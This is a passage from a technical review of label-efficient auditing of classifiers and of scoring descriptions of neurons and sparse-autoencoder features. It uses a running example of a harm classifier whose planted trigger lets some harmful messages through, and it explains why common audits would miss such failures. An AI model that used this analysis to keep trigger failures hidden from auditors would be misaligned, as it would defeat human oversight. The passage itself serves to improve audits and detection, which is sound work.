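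On MNIST, where the classifier fails on about 7% of images, DeepEST exposed 5.5 times as many failures as random sampling. On CIFAR100, the classifier fails on about 39% of images, so even a perfect scheme could expose only 2.6 times as many failures as random sampling.

The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of scheme. On MNIST, SUPS exposed 70 failures when it used lack of confidence as the score, but only about 25 with either measure of surprise (DSA or LSA). DeepEST exposed 73 with DSA but only 36 with LSA.

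The schemes ranked differently on the accuracy of their estimates. DeepEST and 2-UPS were the least accurate, and the other six, including simple random sampling, were about equally accurate in most comparisons. The variance formula for random draws gives a typical error with 200 labels of about 1.8 percentage points on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR100, so most of the schemes had errors of roughly this size.

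The clearest figures come from a separate task, in which two networks predicted the steering angle of a car. Accuracy here means 1 minus the mean squared error of the predicted angle. With LSA as the score, DeepEST's estimate of accuracy had a typical error (the square root of the median squared error) of 3.2% for one network and 3.9% for the other. The corresponding errors for 2-UPS were 4.2% and 2.1%. The best scheme for each network had an error of 0.4%.

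For the image classifiers, the scheme that exposed the most failures was usually one of the worst at estimating accuracy. In Guerriero and colleagues' 24 comparisons of estimation, SSRS came in the top three 22 times and DeepEST never did. But a scheme can do reasonably well at both. SUPS exposed almost five times as many failures as random sampling on MNIST, and it came in the top three for estimation 11 times, compared with 12 for random sampling. For one of the steering networks, SSRS had the most accurate estimate and found 31 large errors, compared with 33 for the scheme that found the most and 18 for random sampling. Asgari and colleagues had a similar result on code.

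Which score worked best also depended on the aim. The lack-of-confidence score exposed the most failures in 243 of 270 image-classification comparisons, but DSA gave the most accurate estimate more often (112 times against 73).

The importance-weighted estimate from 2-UPS jumped whenever the sample included a failure that had been scored as safe, such as an image that the network misclassified with high confidence. Such failures carry large weights, like the unflagged failures in the message pool. On one MNIST network, 2-UPS had by far the highest RMSE but a median squared error in line with the other schemes, because most of its audits were fine and a few were far off.

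More labels didn't reliably reduce the RMSE. Guerriero and colleagues also tried budgets of 50, 100, 400 and 800 labels. The RMSE was lower with 50 labels than with 800 in five combinations of network, scheme and score, three of which used 2-UPS. This is probably because a small sample seldom includes one of the heavily weighted failures, so over 30 repetitions its estimates can look more accurate than they are. The number of failures exposed, however, roughly doubled whenever the budget doubled.

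### Rare categories

Accuracy says little about a classifier for something rare, so researchers often use the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the classifier's positive decisions that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives don't appear in the formula, so F1, like recall, is hard to estimate by labelling randomly chosen examples.

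Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, estimate F1 with fewer than 300 labels. Importance sampling needs to know how likely each image is to belong to the category, but a neural network's scores are often poor estimates of this. Correcting them is called calibration, and it also needs labels. Their method uses the same labels for both purposes:

1. Fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The curve may rise or stay level as the score increases, but never fall. In the first round there are no labels, so the method fits the curve to the classifier's own decisions.
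2. Use these probabilities and the current estimate of F1 to calculate the proposal distribution.
3. Draw images from it and label them, starting with 10 and doubling the number each round.
4. Calculate the weighted estimate of F1, then return to step 1 with the new labels.

The final answer is a weighted average of the last few estimates. If c is the calibrated probability that an image belongs to the category and G is the current estimate of F1, the proposal gives each image a selection probability proportional to

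- √(c(1 − G)² + (1 − c)G²/4) if the classifier accepted it
- (G/2) × √c if the classifier rejected it

For a rejected image, c is the chance that the rejection is a failure, so this is the same square-root rule that applies to failure rates. If G is 0.5, an accepted image that certainly doesn't belong gets a sampling weight of 0.25, and a rejected image with a 1% chance of belonging gets 0.025. The rejected image is a tenth as likely to be drawn, but there may be thousands like it.

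The main test used ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories. Poms and colleagues treated each category as a separate yes-or-no problem, in pools of about 1.2 million and 50,000 images. They chose classifiers trained with only 1% of the usual labels, since people who can't get many labels for training can't get many for testing either. With fewer than 100 labels, their method estimated F1 with a mean squared error below 0.01, which means a typical error of less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some competing methods needed up to ten times as many labels to do as well.

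One comparison method labelled only the top-scored images. It performed poorly in the larger pool because it missed the false negatives, and it consistently overestimated F1 in the smaller pool. With several hundred labels it caught up in the smaller pool, where each category has only about 50 images and the top of the ranking eventually includes most of them. The experiment also tested the two parts of the full method separately. Calibration with randomly chosen labels was no better than random sampling below 100 labels. Importance sampling with uncalibrated scores beat random sampling but was less accurate than the full method.

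To avoid wasting labels, the method draws only from the top of the ranking. In round i, it considers 3(i + 1) times as many images as the classifier accepted, so the limit loosens with each round. This matters a great deal for rare triggers because an image below the limit has no chance of selection. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample false negatives, but found that the fall in variance outweighed the bias.

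In the message pool, an F1 estimate could be close to the true value even if the auditor found none of the failures they were looking for. Suppose the classifier blocks 900 messages, all of them harmful, and misses the 100 with the trigger. The thousand labels run out in the seventh round, when the method is drawing from the 21,600 messages with the highest harm scores. If the trigger lowers its messages' scores enough to keep them out of that group, the auditor finds no false negatives and estimates an F1 of 1, when the true value is 0.95. This would count as a good result in the experiment, because an error of 0.05 is smaller than the typical error on ImageNet.

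Poms and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the variance from a single audit. They compared its results with the actual spread of ten independent audits in the larger pool. The two agreed closely, although the formula gave slightly low values for very small samples. In one example, an auditor who wanted a variance of 0.01 could have stopped after about 40 labels. These results are averages over 1,000 categories, so the variance estimate could still be badly wrong in a particular audit. The formula measures only the spread of the estimates, so it doesn't account for the bias from ignoring the bottom of the ranking.

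An auditor can reuse labels collected for one classifier to evaluate another, such as an updated version. When Poms and colleagues evaluated a network using a sample chosen for a similar network, the mean squared error of the estimate was at most twice that from a sample chosen for the network itself. However, the networks all did the same task and made similar mistakes.

They also point out that the "true" F1 in such experiments is uncertain. Across random sets of 50,000 fully labelled ImageNet images, the F1 for a category had a standard deviation of about 0.055. A scheme that exactly reproduces the F1 for the whole pool could therefore still be off by that much for future images.

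### Strata and weights together

A company that monitors a classifier in use often sends examples to its labellers in one batch, so it can't adjust the sampling probabilities as labels come in. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) propose a scheme for this situation in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the pool into strata and allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, they draw examples with unequal probabilities, favouring those that look suspicious, and calculate a weighted failure rate. The overall estimate is the average of these rates, weighted by stratum size.

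The combined scheme is meant to benefit from a good score through its weights and to protect against a bad one through its strata. The paper gives a condition for beating each of the two methods it combines. The scheme beats ordinary stratified sampling if the unequal draws reduce the variance within strata on average, even if they increase it in some strata.

The condition for beating ordinary importance sampling is more complicated. Let w be a stratum's share of the pool, r the share of draws that ordinary importance sampling would give it, T the variance of the weighted results within it, and π its failure rate. The combined scheme is at least as good if

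the sum of (r − w) × T over all strata + the variance of π between strata ≥ 0

The last term is the benefit of removing differences between strata. The sum is negative when ordinary importance sampling would have given the strata with the highest variance less than their share of the draws. This can easily happen, because fewer draws mean larger weights. But the proof mistakenly assumes that the average weighted result in a stratum equals the stratum's failure rate, which is true only if r equals w. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what affects the gain than for estimating its size, and an auditor couldn't calculate it without knowing where the failures are.

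In the message pool, combining stratification with importance sampling can give a less precise estimate than importance sampling alone. Suppose the proposal gives half the draws to flagged messages, but the auditor also uses the flag to define the strata. Flagged messages are 1% of the pool, so they get only 10 of the 1,000 labels, and every message within a stratum has the same chance of being drawn. The standard deviation of the estimated number of failures is then 315, compared with 203 for importance sampling alone and 316 for random sampling, so the stratification removes almost all the benefit of the flag. If the auditor had stratified by something else, such as language, the draws within each language would still have favoured flagged messages.

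Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the scheme on six pools. The table shows the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each scheme. A value of 2 means that random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same accuracy, and a value below 1 means that random sampling did better.

| Pool | Failure rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
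| Credit card defaults | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR10 | 18.8% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Small set of digits | 3.8% | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| MNIST | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The largest gains were in the two pools with the rarest failures. With 100 randomly chosen examples labelled on MNIST, the typical error was about 1 percentage point, as large as the failure rate. The combined scheme reduced the error to a third of a point. For the industrial classifier, which has about 1,500 failures among 342,035 examples, the combined scheme gave a typical error of about 0.12 points with 500 labels, compared with 0.30 for random selection.

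On the breast cancer data, importance sampling did worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide. Adding strata corrected this, probably because the strata were partly based on the same score and so stopped the proposal from moving labels between high and low scores. The same effect is harmful when the score is good. With 80 labels on the small set of digits, importance sampling had a value of 3.44 alone and 2.20 with strata.

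The credit card result of 1.42 in the table makes the combined scheme look better than it should. It is the highest of eight results in the paper's appendix, which cover budgets between 200 and 2,000 labels. The scheme did worse than random sampling at four of those budgets. The standard errors were between 0.10 and 0.18, so most of the results are compatible with no gain.

On MNIST, the shape of the proposal distribution affected the results more than the strata did. The figures in the table come from selecting images in proportion to the fourth root of the classifier's lack of confidence. With the square root, importance sampling rose from 7.84 to 12.56 and the combined scheme from 8.97 to 14.36. The square root is also the recommended choice in theory if lack of confidence equals the chance of failure. Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method, which updates the proposal after each batch,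 scored 10.31, between the two versions of the combined scheme. An auditor with no labels would have to choose between those versions on theory alone.

### Failures that the classifier is confident about

Most of these scores use the classifier's uncertainty, but the classifier may not be at all uncertain about the failures with a trigger in the message pool. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) looked at this problem in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, which tested programs that sort a person's email or news. Only the user knows where a message belongs, and few users will check more than a couple of dozen, so they used test sets of 5 to 25 messages.

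The experiment used two kinds of text classifier on newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and one Enron employee's email. It compared random selection with three rankings, which put these messages at the top:

- those with the lowest confidence
- those least similar, on average, to the training messages
- those with the fewest of the 20 words that are most useful for telling categories apart

Testing the examples the classifier was least confident about exposed the most failures in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. One classifier for Reuters stories was wrong 3.5% of the time, but 63% of the stories chosen this way were failures. A user who checked 25 of them would find about 16 failures, compared with about one in a random 25. Choosing typical examples of each category, as a user might do without guidance, was usually no better than random selection and sometimes worse.

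Groce and colleagues also checked whether the rankings were just finding the same fault many times. They kept only one message from each group of similar messages and repeated the selection. The two best rankings, by low confidence and by distance from the training data, exposed almost as many failures as before.

They then counted only "surprise failures", wrong answers to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 50%. Ranking by low confidence was, almost by definition, useless for finding these. Ranking by distance from the training data did significantly better than random selection in three of the six combinations, at every confidence threshold from 50% to 90%. It did badly for one of the newsgroup classifiers, probably because many of its failures were posts that could belong to either of two similar groups. Ranking by missing words beat random selection at some thresholds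 in two combinations.

So a ranking can find confident failures, but it has to be based on how unusual each input is instead of how uncertain the classifier is about it. Such a ranking would help find failures caused by an odd spelling that the classifier never saw in training. It would be less useful if the training data contained many messages with that spelling, wrongly labelled harmless, because test messages with the spelling would then look familiar.

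In a follow-up study, 48 people each spent ten minutes with each version of the program, looking for the classifier's mistakes, about 30 in all, among 200 newsgroup messages. Participants found 12.2 on average with the low-confidence ranking, 10.3 with distance, 10.0 with missing words and 6.5 without any ranking. One of the hardest mistakes to find was a short request for information about a missionary aviation group, which the classifier had put under computers instead of religion with high confidence. With the missing-words ranking, which had exposed the fewest failures in the automated experiments, 19 of 23 participants found it, compared with 9 of 24 with low confidence and 11 of 25 with distance.

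The participants also made labelling mistakes. Of the messages they marked as definitely misfiled, only 77% were misfiled according to the dataset's labels. The program then copied each verdict to similar messages in the same category. Of these copied verdicts, 92% of the approvals were correct, but only 19% of the rejections were. Hidden-label experiments usually leave out this source of error, because they answer every query with the stored label and treat it as correct.

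### Rarer failures than the pools contain

The lowest failure rate in the *DeepSample* image experiments was 5.2%, which is 520 times the rate in the message pool. Even the industrial classifier's failure rate is 44 times the message pool's. A random sample of 200 contains about ten failures at a rate of 5.2%, but at the message pool's rate of one in 10,000 it has a 98% chance of containing none. The finding that random sampling estimates accuracy about as well as most other schemes therefore doesn't apply to failures this rare. The larger gains on MNIST and the industrial classifier suggest that a good score is more useful when failures are rarer, but this is an extrapolation.

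Labelling budgets are also large relative to the pools. *CAFD* (2026), which proposes another way to rank images for labelling, describes its budgets of 1% to 12% of the test set as realistic for auditors with few labels. In a pool of a million messages, 1% would be 10,000 labels, ten times the auditor's budget.

A more realistic experiment would be hard to build. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 images has a single failure, so researchers would need about a million labelled images to get a hundred failures. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate, because a labelling error rate of one in a thousand would produce about ten times as many false alarms as real failures.

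A total count of failures also gives little information about triggers. Guerriero and colleagues count 80 misclassified digits as 80 failures, however many causes they have. *CAFD* counts distinct faults instead, which is closer to what an auditor needs. But, as with planted triggers, even an auditor who has every label can't find a trigger that is absent from the pool.

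## Experiments on descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers often describe a unit of a neural network in a few words, such as "names of dog breeds". Such a description can serve as a classifier. A reader uses it to predict which inputs will activate the unit, then compares the predictions with the unit's actual activations. If the unit also activates on a few passages about sausages, the description misclassifies all of them. These failures have a common trigger, and a researcher will notice them only if the test set includes some of those passages.

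In the message audit, the auditor could run the classifier on every message, but correct answers were harder to get. In a test of a unit's description, the correct answer is the unit's activation, which a computer can record for every input in the pool. Applying the description is the harder step, because a person or a language model has to read each passage and decide whether it fits. A researcher can therefore list every passage in the pool that activates the unit without knowing which of them the description covers.

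*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a unit's activation as the thing to predict. Recall is therefore the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. Recall falls if the description misses a second context in which the unit activates. Precision falls if the description is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that activates on dogs. The two terms would be swapped in a test of how well the unit detects dogs.

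### Sparse-autoencoder features

Single neurons are hard to describe because most activate in several unrelated contexts. To get simpler units, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations in one layer of a language model. The autoencoder has one hidden layer, several times larger than the language model's layer, and is trained to reproduce the original activations using only a few hidden units, called features, at a time. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so language models usually write and score the descriptions.

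Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a feature's description should work as a yes-or-no classifier that separates activating passages from the rest. They say activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each feature, so these passages are at least as rare as the failures in the message pool.

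Even a large pool of text can miss some features entirely. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text. In autoencoders with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features never activated. On text closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% never did. If the choice of text can leave out every example that activates a feature, it can also leave out one of the contexts in which a feature activates.

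### What goes into a scoring set

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI wrote descriptions of neurons from top-activating examples and then scored them. They gave GPT-4 only the description and asked it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages, a procedure called simulation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The test passages were "top-and-random": some activated the neuron most strongly, and the others were chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that including the top passages makes the score less noisy with little extra computation, but also biases it. A passage that activates the neuron weakly can only be included by random selection, which is very unlikely to pick it.

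In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) drew examples from different levels of activation. This includes weaker activations, but it changes what an average score means. If the levels are intervals of equal width, the top level might hold ten passages and the bottom level thousands. Taking the same number from each would give the strongest activations far more influence on the average than their share of the passages, unless the researcher weighted each level by its size, as in other stratified samples.

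Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 that didn't. Because each decile contains a tenth of all activating passages, an unweighted average over the 100 activating passages in the test estimates recall across the whole range of activation strengths.

Precision is different because activating passages make up half of the scoring set but only a tiny fraction of ordinary text. If a description fits 80% of the activating passages and 1% of the others, then in a scoring set with 100 passages of each kind, it fits 81 passages, 80 of which activate the feature. Its precision is about 99%. If the feature activates on 0.01% of passages in ordinary text, the same description has a precision of only 0.8% there.

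The study used two main tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads a description and a passage and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which makes it practical to test a wider range of passages.

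### Descriptions written from top examples

Paulo and colleagues wrote descriptions from 40 activating passages per feature, chosen in three ways: from the top of the ranking, at random from all activating passages, or from across the deciles. (The earlier finding that random examples make poor descriptions concerned text in general, most of which doesn't activate the unit at all.)

Descriptions written from top examples were more concise and rejected non-activating passages more reliably, but they missed more of the activating ones. Their accuracy fell faster than that of the other descriptions as the activations became weaker. On average, they scored lower in both detection and fuzzing. If the study had tested them only on top examples, it would have missed this weakness, because it would have checked each description on the same kind of passage used to write it.

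Descriptions based on the wider samples were sometimes so broad that they were uninformative about the feature. Some features have no simple description in terms of inputs. One of them made the model produce words connected with reputation, but activated on varied passages where such a word was likely to come next.

How well each method finds a second context depends on how rare that context is and how weakly it activates the feature. Suppose a feature activates on 10,000 passages, of which 500 belong to a second context, all in the half with weaker activations. The top 40 passages include none of them. A random sample of 40 activating passages has an 87% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 scoring passages spread evenly over the activation deciles has a 99.5% chance. If the second context covers only 10 of the 10,000 passages, these chances fall to about 4% and 9.5%. Spreading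 the sample evenly over the deciles barely helps with such a rare context, for the same reason that proportional partition testing barely beats random testing.

Even when the sample includes the second context, the description may omit it. The experiment's prompt instructed the describing model to cover what was common in the examples and allowed it to ignore uninformative ones. The model might well treat two passages about sausages among 38 about dogs as uninformative. Omitting them would lower the description's recall by only a few points, and the drop would look like scattered mistakes until someone read the passages the description missed.

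The ranking also depends on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the top examples for the same unit in the language model BERT could suggest one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. A researcher who used only one dataset would have seen a consistent pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

### What a top-activating test measures

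In the most common test with human raters, the raters see a unit's top-activating inputs and judge whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall. It also counts an input as activating only if it ranks near the top, so it measures recall only for the strongest activations.

They illustrate the problem with a unit that activates on pets and six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "pet" has a recall of 100%, but so does "animal", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. A rater who saw only the three pets could not tell which description was better. Precision has the opposite weakness, since it is 100% for "dog" even though that description misses the cat.

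To check scoring methods more generally, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known or well-fitting concepts and corrupted the concept labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell noticeably, averaged over experiments with image and language models. The last column shows how well each method ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones in a separate test, where 1 is perfect.

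| Scoring method | Score fell: missing labels | Score fell: extra labels | Ranking of correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The last two rows of the table use the same formula on different test examples. Choosing the examples by the top-and-random method made the score that was best at ranking descriptions the worst in the table.

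Each top-and-random set had 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Suppose a unit activates on 0.2% of inputs, and its description also fits another 0.2% that don't activate it. The random half has only about a 5% chance of including one of those inputs. Otherwise, the set contains no evidence that the description is too broad.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on non-activating inputs, fails the extra-labels test for a similar reason. There are so many non-activating inputs that a few extra false positives hardly change the accuracy on them, even if the false positives outnumber the correct positive predictions.

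Direct tests had already cast doubt on top-and-random scores. In 2023, Huang and colleagues examined descriptions from the OpenAI project in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Oikarinen and colleagues report that some descriptions with very high scores had relatively low F1, which they attribute to the sampling. Huang and colleagues also found that a high score didn't mean a description captured the neuron's causal role in the model.

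Passing both label tests is a minimal requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. The tests remove half the labels or double them, whereas a rare second context might account for one activation in twenty. They also remove labels at random, so they don't show what happens when the missing inputs all activate the unit only weakly.

Correlation can even favour a description that leaves out a weak second context. Suppose a unit activates on 1% of inputs, with an activation of 10 on 95% of those and 2 on the other 5%, which belong to a second context. A description that covers only the main context has a correlation of 0.999 with the activations, while one that correctly covers both has a correlation of 0.984, because yes-or-no answers don't distinguish strong activations from weak ones. This might be acceptable when the unit's typical behaviour is the main interest, but finding rare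 contexts requires measuring recall separately at each level of activation.

### Importance sampling for human raters

Measuring correlation over a whole dataset of 50,000 images would cost about $600 for a single description of a single neuron if people had to label every input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, reduce this cost by importance sampling.

Correlation is the average, over all the images, of the product of the neuron's standardised activation and the standardised concept label (1 if the description fits the image, 0 if it doesn't). Activations and labels are each standardised by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The ideal proposal selects each image in proportion to the absolute size of its product. Because the labels are unknown, the study estimates them with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches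 an image. It assigns 80% of the selection probability in proportion to the absolute size of the estimated products and spreads the other 20% evenly over all the images, then weights the raters' answers in the usual way.

The 20% drawn evenly makes this a defensive mixture, which keeps every weight at 5 or below. The estimate is only approximately unbiased, because the correlation also depends on a standard deviation estimated from the same labels.

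The saving is large because most concepts are rare. If a description fits 50 of the 50,000 images, a uniform sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them, in which case the correlation cannot be estimated. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a saving over uniform sampling of about 13 times in its abstract and about 15 times in its comparison of sampling methods. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported about 30 times. That version added a tiny constant to the products instead of mixing in uniform draws.

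As in the message pool, how much importance sampling helps depends heavily on the guide. With 180 images per neuron, the average error of a uniform sample was 68% of the true correlation for neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. Importance sampling cut this to 9%. For neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either method.

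The study's raters, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, also made mistakes in about 23% of their individual answers. The earlier version, which used five neurons chosen for their unambiguous concepts, found an error rate of 13%. If three raters made mistakes independently at a rate of 23%, their majority vote would be wrong about 13% of the time. Labelling 50,000 images this way for a concept that appears in 50 of them would produce about 6,700 false positives.

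*Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule to convert votes on whether a concept is present into a probability. With a starting probability of 5%, three votes in favour out of three raise the probability to about 66%, while two out of three raise it to only 15%. The starting probability can also come from SigLIP. Together with importance sampling, this reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 40.

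The main study compared five ways of writing descriptions, using 100 neurons from each of two image models. The 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions cost $2,160 in total. The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to account for the full range of activations, but even its average correlation was low, at about 0.2. Two methods based on large language models, which concentrate on the highest-activating examples, did no better than simpler ones.

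The ranking is less certain than it looks, because SigLIP helped produce the winning descriptions and also supplied the starting probabilities for the ratings. When the study used the same starting probability for every image, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over one competitor was not statistically significant on either model.

A proposal that is good for measuring correlation can still be poor at finding a second context in which the neuron activates. Suppose the neuron activates equally on the 50 images that fit the description and on 25 others, and SigLIP labels every image correctly. The standardised label is about a thousand times larger in absolute value for an image that fits than for one that doesn't. The proposal therefore concentrates on the 50, and each of the other 25 is no more likely to be selected than under uniform sampling. A sample of 180 images has about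 a 9% chance of including at least one of those 25.

The researcher could still tell from the estimated correlation that something was missing. If the researcher calculates the neuron's mean and standard deviation from all 50,000 images, the estimate should be about 0.82 instead of 1. But the sample would usually contain no example of what else activates the neuron. The researcher could find out by looking at all 75 activating images. Listing them requires no human labels, and labeling them all requires 75, fewer than half the 180 needed for the sample.

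### When the draw changes the score

Descriptions of a feature are scored on one sample of passages, so their ranking might change with a different sample. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time: the random draw of activating passages, the collection of text, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of each description.

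They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The second term is how much the same feature's score changes from one condition to the next. A value near 1 means the scores mostly reflect stable differences between features, and van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives Pythia's values first and Apertus's second. Purity, the fourth score, measures whether a feature activates strongly only for the described concept.

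| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the passages usually affected scores far more than rewording the description did. For simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw of passages gave essentially no information about its score on another. Detection was the most stable measure overall, while fuzzing scores changed a great deal even when only the description's wording changed. Yet in Paulo and colleagues' study, fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than detection did (a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.59).

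Most of this was not visible in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for simulation, detection and purity scores, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw of passages overlapped with those on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so a researcher who picked the ten best-described features for further study would usually get an almost entirely different ten after redrawing the passages.

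If repeated draws are independent, averaging detection scores over about 14 draws would raise their consistency to 0.75 on Pythia, and averaging over about 40 would do the same on Apertus. No practical number of draws would achieve this for simulation scores, because their estimated consistency is zero or below.

The effect of changing the collection of text is harder to interpret. A feature that activates on computer code should have different examples in Wikipedia, so a description that fits one set might reasonably fail on the other. But the top-ten lists also differed between the Pile and C4, both of which van der Ben and colleagues regard as general web text.

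Their pools were small, which may account for some of the instability. Each had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. Requiring at least ten activating passages would have removed 51% of the Apertus features. The experiment also used one layer per model and a single scoring model. A low intraclass correlation doesn't necessarily mean large errors, since it also falls when the features are all about equally well described.

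### Scores without the description

The way a researcher builds a test item can give away its answer. In the October 2026 preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen looked for such clues in public data, mainly from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features, their descriptions and the results of past fuzzing tests. The sample had 500 random features of the language model GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored tests.

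The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the activation peaked at the middle token. The middle token was therefore nearly always marked in activating passages and nearly always unmarked in non-activating ones. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description or the words of the passage, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read both averaged 0.838.

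However, Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had produced them. With randomly placed marks on the non-activating passages, the rule's score fell to 0.880, and it beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. A second rule used only the number of marks, which was higher in non-activating passages (3.6 on average, against 1.9), and scored 0.969. This rule is less open to this doubt because the number doesn't depend on where the program placed the marks, although it still relies on the reconstructed procedure.

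Chen also proved a limit on such rules. Take any set of possible mark patterns, and compare the probability that an activating passage has a pattern from that set with the probability that a non-activating one does. If D is the largest difference for any such set, then

highest possible balanced accuracy = (1 + D)/2

When the marks follow the same distribution in activating and non-activating passages, D is zero and no rule based on marks alone can do better than chance. One way to achieve this is to copy the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen activating passage onto each non-activating one. Chen derived this solution but didn't build or test it.

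Top-and-random sets contain a different clue, because OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity everywhere in the first five passages and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this clue, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data. Still, the result shows how much of a top-and-random score can come from telling top passages apart from random ones, without knowing which words in them activate the neuron.

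None of this proves that the language models followed the clues in Neuronpedia's data. The middle-token clue pointed to the wrong answer in only a few fuzzing items, 16 for each model, and the models rarely followed it there. Chen couldn't determine whether they used the number of marks. A model that used the number of marks would also answer "yes" for an activating passage from a second context that the description omits, and the test would count that answer as a success for the description.

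To remove the position clue, Chen cut new passages at random points in ordinary text, so that the peak could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, then predicted the activations of 49 features from their descriptions. The average correlation was 0.331, compared with 0.013 when Chen swapped the descriptions between features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones, so these scores do depend on the content of the descriptions.

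Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages, at 0.478 for the same features. But the features ranked fairly similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test Chen specified in advance didn't show that the position clue changed the order. The new passages also differed in length and in the share that activated the feature, so the clue may not explain the whole drop.

Chen found another fault in delphi, the program that Paulo and colleagues released for scoring descriptions. The version Chen examined uses the same random seed to select the passages for writing a description and the passages for testing it. As a result, 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature had already been used to write the description.

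## Experiments in which people or programs search for failures

A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Suppose the message auditor finds that the classifier let through a harmful message with an odd spelling. The auditor looks for more messages with that spelling, and 40 of the next 50 are failures. The search has a yield of 80%, but the failure rate in the pool is still 0.01%. Another auditor who started from a different message might have read as many messages and found no failures.

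Adaptive importance sampling also uses earlier results to choose inputs, but it records each input's probability of selection, so the results can be weighted to correct for the inputs it favours. An auditor following a hunch has no such probabilities. The number of failures found therefore depends on the searcher's skill, luck and persistence as well as on the classifier, and a search that finds none doesn't support an upper limit on the failure rate like the one given by the rule of three.

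Searchers can also write their own inputs, which lets them find a trigger that is absent from the pool. But some of the failures they find this way may never occur in use.

### An injury classifier

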